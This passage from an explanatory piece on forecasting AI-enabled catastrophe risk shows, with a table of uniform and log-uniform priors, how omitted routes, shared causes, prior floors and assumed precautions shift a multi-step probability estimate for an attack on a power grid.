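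| Assumption | Total with uniform priors | Total with log-uniform priors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 0.024% |
| Another route to the catastrophe adds 0.1 percentage points | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| There is a 5% chance that the ceiling for step 2 is wrong and the true value is 60% | 1.25% | 0.048% |
| A common cause puts all three steps at the same relative position in their ranges | 2% | 0.39% |

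Each change raises the lower estimate by a larger factor than the higher one. The omitted route, perhaps an attack on water supplies instead of power, raises the uniform total by a tenth and the log-uniform total fivefold. An analyst who reports a very low figure therefore has to search more thoroughly for other routes.

A cause shared by several steps has the largest effect. If AI progresses quickly, for example, capable systems may appear sooner, more people may be able to use them, and defenders may have less time to prepare. If the steps are fully linked, treating them as independent under log-uniform priors would make the total 16 times too low. The ceilings still multiply to 8%, so that figure would be inflated about 20-fold instead of 330-fold.

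The floors, or lower ends, of the log-uniform priors need checking too. The team set each floor at a thousandth of its ceiling. Setting the floors at a millionth would reduce the total to 0.003%, while setting them at a tenth would raise it to 0.48%. The ceiling for step 3 is 40%, so its floor is a failure rate of 0.04%. If similar defences have never failed less than 5% of the time, the team has no good reason to include such low values.

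A figure may also be low because the forecaster assumes that people will take precautions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If everyone expects engineers to deflect it, the forecast chance of extinction may be close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection. The team therefore needs to say whether its estimate for step 3 is based on current defences or on those it expects in future. If the team assumes that utilities will strengthen the grid, the resulting low figure doesn't justify skipping that work.
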